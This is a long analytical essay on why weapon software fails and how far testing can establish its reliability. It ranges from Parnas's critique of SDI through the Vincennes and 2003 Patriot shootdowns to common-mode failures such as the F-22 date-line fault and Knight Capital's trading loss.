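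Parnas set out his reasons in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He did not argue that the software was certain to fail. He argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting it, for several connected reasons:

- Programs that aim weapons contain assumptions about their targets. The Soviet Union could change its warheads and decoys on the day of the attack, and some of those assumptions would then be wrong.
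- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war. Even minor changes to the software of military aircraft require ground tests and flight tests that come close to battle conditions, and bugs still appear in combat.
- Military software becomes reliable because people repair it in use. Helicopters carried programmers out to Navy ships, and in Vietnam crews wrote debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that held their computers. A nuclear attack would be over before anyone could do this.
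- The program would be larger than any before it, and different organisations would keep changing its parts independently.

Parnas thought better programming methods would reduce errors but not remove the need for realistic tests. He also expected little from mathematical proof, because nobody knew enough about the attack to specify adequately what the software should do. He trusted the rule-based artificial intelligence of the time even less than badly structured ordinary programs, because its developers kept adding rules for cases the old ones had missed and nobody could predict when it would fail.

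In reply, *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft by the computer scientist John McCarthy, denied that computer science sets any limit on the number of correct lines people can write. It cited the success of AT&T's telephone switching software, which had close to 50 million lines. That example answers the claim that large programs can't work, but not Parnas's point about testing, because telephone switches handled real calls every day, so engineers could find and fix their faults. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini note that the US telephone system, which had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, suffered a large outage in January 1990.

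The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave a more substantial answer in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It agreed that software was the programme's most important problem, and blamed the practice of designing the weapons before writing the software to control them. It proposed an architecture with much less coordination between the parts. If each group of satellites could fight mostly on its own, engineers could test a few groups and infer how the whole system would perform.

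This would make testing much easier, but tests of a few groups reveal little about failures that occur only when all the groups are fighting at once, or about a defect that a new kind of decoy triggers in every group.

The two sides also judged the system against different goals. Parnas took Reagan's aim literally and asked for extremely high confidence that the system would work when needed. The Eastport panel did not expect early versions to provide a near-perfect defence, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain of success. A shield that stopped half the missiles might create that uncertainty, but it would fall far short of Reagan's aim.

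The argument continued for years. In May 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that software problems would cause a catastrophic failure of the defence. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected the office's findings. The United States never built the full system, so neither view was tested in practice.

### Does the argument apply to Golden Dome?

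President Trump ordered a new national missile shield in January 2025. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is meant to stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 Trump said its success rate would be very close to 100 percent.

By that standard, most of Parnas's argument still holds. An enemy can still change its decoys, and nobody can rehearse a full nuclear attack. The boost phase, when orbiting interceptors can most easily hit a missile, still lasts only a few minutes. Today's much faster computers can simulate far more battles than those of 1985, but the decoys in a simulation behave as its programmers expect.

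One of Parnas's premises has weakened. He thought that good software depends on experience with similar systems, and there was none for SDI. Since then, Patriot, Aegis and other missile defences have fired at real missiles in combat, so engineers know far more about the separate parts and about defending against small attacks. They still have no combat experience of a large attack on the whole network, or of weapons in orbit.

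Parnas was mainly concerned that the shield would fail to stop an attack. A shield can also cause an accident by firing when there is no attack, for instance at a rocket carrying a satellite, but this is easier to test for. Operators could run the sensors and software for years with the weapons locked and count how often the system would have fired at something harmless. The count would be good evidence of how the system behaves on ordinary days, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave in a crisis, when jamming, debris and unusual launches might all occur at once.

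### Components that learn from data

A learned component is harder to test than ordinary code because it has no written rule to test against. With ordinary code, testers can read the specification and choose cases on either side of each limit, such as 256 and 257 objects if the limit is 256. They can also check whether their tests have run every branch of the program. A typical image-recognition model performs the same arithmetic on every picture, so a test with one picture can run nearly all its code but show almost nothing about how the model will classify other pictures.

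Testers have to rely on large sets of examples instead. The earlier rule applies to pictures as it does to hours. If a model identifies 3,000 test pictures without a mistake, its error rate is below one in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. A drone that examines 1,000 objects a day could still make almost one mistake a day.

This result also applies only to pictures like the ones in the test. If the 3,000 pictures all show vehicles on clear days, the result doesn't reliably show how the software will handle birds in fog. Adding more pictures of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't cover birds in fog.

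With hand-written software, testers can use their knowledge of the job to guess where trouble is likely. This works less well for neural networks, the usual kind of learned model, because they make mistakes that no person would. Scharre writes that such systems may behave well under most conditions, but operators cannot confidently tell where those conditions end. Scharre also quotes a 2015 report by the US Air Force's chief scientist, which took a similar view of autonomy software as a whole and said that it has too many possible states to test each one.

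Repairs are also harder to check in a trained model. A programmer who enlarges the ship's table changes a few lines, and colleagues can see which other parts of the program use them. Training the model on foggy pictures to correct its mistake about birds may alter millions of its internal numbers. The model might then recognise birds but miss a type of missile that it used to detect, so testers have to repeat the old tests as well as add new ones.

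One advantage of learned components is that engineers can cheaply run them on millions of recorded or simulated scenes, so large samples are much easier to obtain than hours of flight. The quality of this evidence depends on whether the scenes resemble those of the next war and are labelled correctly.

### AI that writes code and AI that checks it

AI models also write a growing share of ordinary code. In its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that a programmer could complete securely or insecurely. The models' code contained a security flaw in 45 percent of cases. Veracode sells tools for finding such flaws. The study didn't test human programmers, so it doesn't show whether the models did worse than people would have.

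Markus Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, in *Echoes of AI* (2025). One group added a feature to a web application, some with AI assistance and some without. Other developers, assigned at random, then had to extend that code without AI. The researchers found no significant difference in how easy the code was to work with, whether or not AI had helped write it. This is reassuring about ordinary maintenance, but the experiment did not measure rare failures, which matter most in a weapon.

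Neither study involved military software, and models have improved quickly since 2025. But if AI lets a contractor write three times as much code with the same number of defects per line, the weapon will have three times as many defects.

AI can also find defects. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, measured this in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers planted security flaws in widely used open-source programs. The teams' automated systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 percent, and repaired 43. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

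At that rate, an AI search of a program with 10,000 defects would still miss 1,400. The real number would probably be higher, because the contest concerned security flaws, many of which make a program crash or misuse memory in ways that a tool can detect without information about the program's purpose. Watchkeeper's landing software did not crash or misuse memory when it registered a touchdown while the drone was in a cloud. It was following its specification, and recognising the error requires knowing that a drone 100 metres up cannot be on the ground.

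## When automated weapons hit the wrong target, was the accident avoidable?

Once a weapon is in service, its crew is the last check on its software. Official inquiries have reconstructed how that check failed in several accidents in which a weapon hit an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Investigators and scholars disagree about how to divide the blame among the machine, its crew and its designers, and about whether anyone could have prevented such accidents.

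### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), draws on tapes of data from the ship's Aegis system.

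According to the tapes, Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly as it climbed, but the crew came to believe the plane was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Height in Aegis (feet) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 2,500 | Several operators follow the aircraft on their consoles |
| 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
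| 29 | 7,000 | An officer jumps up and says it may be a commercial flight, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge this |
| 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire while the ship sends more warnings |
| 12 | 12,370 | An operator has begun reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits the airliner |

The F-14 report came from the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. With IFF, a ship or battery sends a radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. The airliner replied only in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The identification supervisor also saw a reply in a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

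Fogarty concluded that this reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but he had to manually move the area his equipment was interrogating to follow it, and he left that area on the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried radio signals unusually far.

Nobody has established why operators reported a descent. Navy medical experts suggested that stress led the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. Fogarty also thought an operator might have confused altitude with distance, which was actually decreasing.

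A third explanation involves a change in the airliner's track number. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, and Aegis then switched to 4131, the number used by the frigate Sides. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) describes a reconstruction by the naval officer Kristen Dotterway, in which 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have seen a different aircraft descending.

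Fogarty found that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the data link between the ships. Yet the inquiry's timeline shows that about two minutes before the launch, an operator selected the old track number, 4474, for five seconds. By then, that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. The record doesn't show that this caused the false reports.

The report states that Aegis "functioned as designed". The officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the reports of a descent without checking the altitude on his own console. Still, the design made the mistake easier, because the four large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to those screens and look for a way to make the interrogated area follow the selected aircraft. Of the five origins of failure, the code was sound, but the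 display and its specification were poor.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings.

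Without the tapes, the crew's account might have been accepted. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first announced that the aircraft was diving, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and outside its air corridor, when it was actually climbing inside the corridor. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the tapes show that altitude only at 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea.

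### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy battery and fired on it. Nobody was hurt. Ding counts all three as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements, although the Patriot didn't fire in the third. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only the two shootdowns, out of 11 engagements, or 18 percent. The other nine were successful engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles.

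Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Patriot therefore shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. Those mistakes made up nearly a fifth of its engagements because enemy missiles were rare. If the system had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have reported as many false missiles as real ones.

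The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began to descend, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent it an electronic identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, believing they were defending themselves.

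The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors. One was the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The computer applied its criteria correctly, so the fault lay in its specification or settings.

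Identification failed on both sides. The battery could interrogate aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but it lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the crew had no warning of it. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any interrogation during the mission.

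The battery also lacked a direct data link to its headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

US Central Command gave a narrower account, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluding that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

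The second shootdown began with an attempt to prevent another accident. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) recounts that after Patriot shot down the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before firing. Their computers stayed in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless a person stops it.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the computers were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready was enough to fire it. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

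Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding describes a likely mechanism. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a "ghost" track that looked like a ballistic missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that both Patriot batteries involved told a command centre they had detected a missile. If the ghost-track explanation is right, the second report did not confirm the first, because the same interference would have produced both.

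The official summary did not explain the misidentification, but found that soldiers had violated launch procedures. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### A gun with a disputed fault

Less is certain about an accident in South Africa in October 2007, when an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired during an exercise and killed nine soldiers around it. The gun can aim automatically with data from a separate fire-control unit, so journalists initially suspected its software. The military's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. People who write about autonomous weapons still cite the accident as an example of computer error, but it isn't evidence about software if the inquiry was right.

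### Must complex weapons sometimes fail?

Three theories offer general explanations for accidents like these. Each is useful only if some possible evidence would count against it.

| Theory | Why accidents happen | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Parts interact in unforeseen ways, too fast for people to step in | Many complex, fast systems run for a very long time without serious accidents, or their accidents mostly have simple, familiar causes |
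| High reliability | The organisation lacks expert crews, constant checking or the habit of learning from small failures | Organisations with all these qualities have as many accidents as others with the same equipment and missions |
| Development lifecycle | Developers hear from users too late to change the design | Systems built with early user feedback have as many accidents as similar systems built without it |

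The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the first theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts of the system affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one part's failure reaches the next too fast for people to step in.

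Ding explains that the remedies for these problems conflict. Small mishaps spread quickly in a tightly coupled system, which calls for central control, but complex problems call for decisions by people on the spot who understand how the system works. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons, and Scharre applied it to autonomous weapons, using the Patriot shootdowns as an example.

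The F/A-18 shootdown fits this theory well. Interference produced a false track, the new standby rule turned an order to prepare into an order to fire, and a friendly aircraft happened to be near enough for the interceptor to find. None of these alone would have killed anyone. The standby rule was itself a safety measure, and Perrow had warned that safeguards can add to a system's complexity.

The causes of the Tornado shootdown were much better known beforehand. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 identification had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it. By the British board's account, the accident was avoidable in more than one way. The board concluded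 that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A weaker version of Perrow's claim still holds. About 60 Patriot batteries operated in the campaign, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were three million sightings, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a mistaken launch, crews would fire at three friendly aircraft on average. Removing the cause of one of these accidents might not prevent the other two.

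Inquiries are poorly suited to testing this idea because they start from a single accident and work backwards. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter, whose crew ejected, and nearly hit another. Navy investigators called the incident preventable, Task & Purpose reported. One officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). But finding a decision that would have prevented one accident doesn't show that better decisions could prevent them all.

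Perrow's theory is also hard to disprove, because it doesn't predict how often accidents should occur. If a weapon runs for twenty years without an accident, a supporter can answer that it has not happened yet.

### Can a good organisation prevent these accidents?

The second theory grew out of studies of organisations that handle dangerous technology with few accidents, such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines. Researchers attribute their safety to several habits. Senior officers defer to whoever knows most about a problem. Crews treat small failures as warnings. When conditions change, the people on the spot can make decisions that are normally made centrally.

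Patriot units in 2003 had few of these habits. Hawley describes a culture in which crews were told to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

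Hawley concludes that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. A person may officially be on the loop, able to stop an attack, but not know enough to recognise when they should.

The theory would predict these accidents, but they don't show that a better organisation would have avoided them. The Vincennes is a harder test for the theory, because Fogarty judged the ship adequately trained and its air-defence team experienced and qualified, apart from one post. The captain's chief adviser on air threats had served aboard for five years. This looks like evidence that a competent crew can still fail, but Ding cites a Newsweek investigation that described the ship's tactical officer as uncomfortable with computers and in the habit of sticking notes on the screen.

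The crew of the frigate Sides watched the same airliner climb, and some thought it was a civilian flight carrying pilgrims. The captain judged it no threat to the Sides. But the Sides was 18 miles away and was not in a gun battle, and the airliner wasn't flying towards it. These circumstances may explain the different outcome more than better organisation does.

The Army reacted to the first Patriot shootdown within days, but its remedy contributed to the second. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign, and no more ballistic missiles came. The rule prevented further mistakes largely by taking Patriot out of use. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so the same rule could have led to deaths in another attack.

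Later reforms had limited success. The Army increased oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

Aircraft carriers' success in avoiding accidents may not transfer to air defence. Ding points out that researchers mostly studied operations such as non-combat flying, in which the Navy could protect safety from competing goals. A Patriot crew has to weigh safety against the risk that waiting too long will let a real missile through.

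### Software that hears from its users too late

Ding argues that both theories start too late because they focus on what happens after a weapon enters service. By then, contractors and procurement officials have made many of the decisions that determine how safe its software is.

The US military has typically bought software through the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and users try it near the end. Ding identifies three ways this can lead to accidents: developers produce confusing displays, fail to foresee how crews will use the system, and leave known problems in place because changing the design has become too expensive. One of Ding's examples is the Patriot at Dhahran, whose developers had not expected crews to run it for days without restarting it.

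Ding tested the argument using process tracing, which follows the chain of decisions behind an event and compares it with what each theory predicts. The study covers four American cases: the Vincennes, the Patriot incidents, a collision at sea and an airlift. Ding chose accidents that other scholars had explained by complexity or poor training. The evidence includes declassified documents, archived online discussions and interviews with people who developed and tested the systems.

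Matt Jaffe was an engineer at RCA, the company that built the Aegis system used on the Vincennes. He had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of Aegis. In the mid-1970s, he pressed for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not add one, so operators in combat had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.

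This is good evidence that someone foresaw the type of error that occurred in 1988, but weaker evidence that the company was negligent. RCA's managers had reasons for refusing, which Jaffe partly accepted. Space on the screen was limited, another indicator might overload operators, and the shape of the radar beam could make the calculation unreliable. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the indicator.

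The Patriot case fits Ding's theory less well. Studies that Hawley worked on before the system entered service in 1984 supported the argument that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, because the software handled ambiguous situations poorly. The Army therefore initially told units not to use that mode. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in 1992 but, by his own account, his warning had no effect.

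The Army had therefore received the crucial advice early and later disregarded it. More contact between soldiers and the contractor, Raytheon, would not necessarily have changed that, and it would not have repaired the transponder on a British aircraft. But earlier feedback might have given operators more ways to intervene, since Hawley also criticises automatic mode for being almost all or nothing.

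### A collision and an airlift

The third accident Ding describes was a ship collision in which no weapon was fired. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's computerised steering system to backup mode, which allowed crew at different stations to take control of the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller.

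Investigators faulted the design for using touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, because sailors could not feel the throttle setting with their hands. They also found that the Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own experts on how people use machines. Crews surveyed after the accident overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

The crew was also exhausted and poorly trained on the system. The captain had grown used to backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because some of the automated functions were hard to understand. This workaround made an accident on the McCain more likely, which is a problem for high-reliability theory because the theory values experienced operators who work around official procedures when they see a need.

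Ding contrasts these accidents with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which released programs in small steps and revised them with users. The airlift carried more than 120,000 people over 17 days. The software began to fail when the number of flights grew beyond what it could handle. Within 12 hours, the developers had made several repairs, using advice from the flight planners.

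The quick repair shows the value of close contact with users, but it doesn't help us choose between Ding's theory and Perrow's. Planning an airlift is loosely coupled compared with air defence, because planners can delay a flight while engineers fix the computer. The Vincennes crew had seven minutes and the Patriot crew had one, so no development method would have let programmers repair those systems before the crews fired. Ding acknowledges that Kabul was a single mission with different stakes. A mistake there would likely have left an aircraft in the air without refuelling support, forcing it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers.

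### The limits of four cases

Four selected cases can show how poor contact with users contributes to an accident, but not how often. The main difficulty is that the waterfall model was the normal way to develop US military software. If 95% of programs were developed that way, about 95% of software accidents would involve the waterfall model even if it had no effect on safety.

Three of the cases are accidents, so the sample leaves out the many waterfall systems that worked for years without an accident. It also includes no software that was developed in small steps and later caused a death. Frequent releases also carry risks, as the F-35's faulty update showed.

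All four cases are American, a limit that Ding attributes to access to records and interviewees. Other armed forces may buy software in a similar way but train and organise their crews differently. Comparing them could help separate the effects of software development from those of how crews are trained and organised.

A stronger test would compare accidents per hour of use for similar weapons that do similar work but were built by the two different methods. It would have to include near misses, because shootdowns are too rare to give a reliable rate. Ding expects long-term studies to become more feasible as the US military moves major systems such as Aegis to more continuous software development.

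## How could one software error cause harm on a mass scale?

The Vincennes stopped firing after two missiles, and each Patriot shootdown in 2003 destroyed one aircraft. Scharre partly credits the Patriot crews, who could see that something had gone wrong and hold back the next launch. The interference behind the F/A-18 shootdown was unusual and probably wouldn't have recurred, but the conditions that led to the Tornado shootdown could easily have arisen again with other friendly aircraft. Scharre thinks a Patriot that nobody could stop might have shot down far more friendly aircraft.

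For an error to kill on a larger scale, a failing weapon has to keep attacking, or many weapons have to fail together.

### How much harm one weapon can do

In Scharre's account, a weapon's damage potential, the harm it can do before a failure ends, depends on five things:

- the hazard of the task, which is greater for a weapon with 2,000-pound bombs than for one with a taser, and greater for civilians if the weapon hunts people rather than tanks
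- the speed at which the weapon attacks one target after another
- the ammunition it carries
- the area it can reach
- the time until someone intervenes

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the harm a failing weapon could do. Suppose the weapon attacks *r* targets an hour, carries ammunition for *m* attacks and has *k* targets within reach, and someone stops it after *t* hours. If each attack does harm *h*, the total is *h* × min(*m*, *k*, *rt*), where "min" means the smallest of the three numbers. The attacks end when the weapon runs out of ammunition or targets, or when someone stops it, whichever happens first.

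The next table applies the formula to a drone that attacks a wrong target every five minutes, in an area with plenty of targets.

| Ammunition | Wrong attacks if stopped after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 20 |

Quick intervention makes a large difference for the drone with 20 missiles but none for the drone with one. A small ammunition load limits the harm even if nobody is watching, and unlike a limit written into the program, it cannot contain a bug.

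Scharre makes a similar comparison with four radar-hunting weapons, assuming that the same defect makes each mistake friendly or civilian radars for enemy ones. The HARM missile flies for only about four and a half minutes, and the crew can stop launching more. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours. Each Harpy can hit only one wrong target, but the crew may be unable to recall those already in the air. A reusable drone with several missiles could stay up for 8 to 24 hours, roam over thousands of miles and attack until its missiles ran out. The fourth weapon is the same drone with an operator who must approve each attack and could halt it after the first mistake.

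A failing weapon can also cause trouble without attacking anyone. John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, told Scharre that an armed drone that ignores commands would work like an accidental minefield, because nobody could safely enter the area it might reach.

### A thousand drones with the same defect

Suppose that 1,000 drones fly a mission, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously. On average, one drone fails per mission. If the failures have separate causes, such as a worn part in one drone and a loose cable in another, they are independent, and the chance that exactly *k* drones fail is C(1000, *k*) × 0.001^*k* × 0.999^(1000−*k*), where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drones from 1,000.

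Suppose instead that all the failures come from one defect in the shared software, which some condition triggers in every drone at once on one mission in 1,000. Each drone still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given mission.

| | Independent failures | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Missions without a failure | 37 percent | 99.9 percent |
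| Missions with exactly one failure | 37 percent | None |
| Ten or more drones fail together | About 1 mission in 9 million | 1 mission in 1,000 |
| All 1,000 fail together | Practically never | 1 mission in 1,000 |

If every failing drone makes four wrong attacks, both fleets average four wrong attacks per mission. The first fleet makes them a few at a time, while the second makes none for years and then 4,000 in one afternoon. A safety standard that sets only an average failure rate would treat the two fleets as equally safe.

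The second case is a common-mode failure, in which many units fail for one shared reason. Scharre gives a civilian example from the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the resulting tsunami flooded 12 of its 13 backup generators, which stood in low-lying areas. Thirteen generators would have been ample protection against separate breakdowns, but they gave little protection against a flood that could disable most of them at once.

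A fleet with a shared defect also gives less warning. After 100 missions, the drones with independent faults would have failed about 100 times, alerting their operators to the problem, while the fleet with the shared defect would have a 90 percent chance of having had no failures.

For the same reason, testing many drones at once can produce less evidence than it seems to. If the whole fleet encounters the trigger together, as it would with a date or a new kind of decoy, 1,000 drones on one mission count as one trial. However many drones fly on each mission, testers would need about 3,000 missions without a fleet-wide failure to show with 95 percent confidence that such failures happen less than once in 1,000 missions.

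Real fleets have both independent faults and shared defects. If only a tenth of the failures came from a shared defect and the rest were independent, the whole fleet would fail together once in 10,000 missions, or about once every 27 years at one mission a day. Independent faults alone would almost never make all the drones fail at once.

Units running identical software fail together only if they meet the triggering condition at the same time. The Patriot's clock error grew with each battery's running time, so the battery at Dhahran was vulnerable when a recently restarted one would have been safe. Dates, satellite-navigation signals and software updates are more dangerous triggers because they can affect a whole fleet within minutes.

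People provide some protection against common-mode failure. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake, because people judge the same situation differently. This protection is weaker when the people all depend on the same computer. If 1,000 operators see the same false symbol on their screens and have been trained to trust it, many of them may approve the same wrong attack.

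### F-22s at the date line

Identical aircraft can all fail from a single trigger, as F-22 fighters did on their way to Japan in February 2007. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) describes how a fault crippled the jets' navigation and hindered their communications as they crossed the international date line. Several pilots tried to restart their systems without success, and the jets returned to Hawaii with the help of tanker aircraft.

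Accounts differ on the number of jets. The Honolulu Advertiser reports six, Scharre eight and FlightGlobal twelve. When FlightGlobal asked about rumours that the date line was the cause, the Air Force confirmed only a software problem in the navigation system. Major Dani Johnson, an Air Force public affairs officer, doesn't mention the date line either (Johnson (2007), in *Raptors arrive at Kadena*).

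Scharre's more dramatic version, a total computer shutdown, comes from a retired general's remarks on CNN, which are reprinted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*. The Honolulu Advertiser's account is milder, since one pilot could still contact Lockheed Martin for help during the flight. In both versions, a group of aircraft lost vital systems on the same flight, so flying together gave the pilots little protection.

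Unlike the Patriot's clock error, the F-22 fault persisted after a restart, presumably because the jets were still in the place that had triggered it. The tankers, a different type of aircraft with different software, evidently kept working. If the jets had been alone or on their way to a battle, the same defect could have caused far more harm than a delayed arrival.

Shared software also made the repair quick. Engineers found the problem within hours, and Time reported that Lockheed had a patch within 48 hours. The Air Force could fix its whole fleet of about 87 F-22s with that one patch. If the fleet had used several different navigation programs, fewer jets would probably have failed on the same day, but engineers would have had more programs to maintain and more defects to find.

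The F-22s lost functions but did not attack anything. A shared defect could cause a mass accident with autonomous weapons only if it left them able to fly, search and fire.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a trading program at the US stockbroker Knight Capital kept running at full speed while trading incorrectly. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US stock-market regulator, the SEC, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the error developed over nine years. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

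The program took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the stock exchanges to fill them. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped sending these smaller orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was complete, but this did no harm as long as nobody used it.

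In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

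Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million.

Between about 8:01 and the opening of the market at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened, senior staff watched a huge position build up in one account but could not quickly find its source. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

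That limit was $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block new orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic cut-off at $2 million would have stopped the program in less than a second, long before anyone could have understood the problem.

Two common precautions, staged installation and variety in software, did not prevent the accident. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but the orders that triggered the defect did not arrive until 1 August, so the staged installation did not reveal it. Variety in software protects a fleet against a shared defect, but leftover old versions can also cause errors. Knight's accident started because one of its eight servers differed from the other seven.

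The comparison with weapons has limits, since a drone cannot launch 1,500 missiles a second and has to return to base to reload. A closer military equivalent would be a central program that assigns targets to many launchers. An error in that program could make 1,000 separate weapons act like one weapon with a very large supply of ammunition, even if the software in each launcher worked perfectly.

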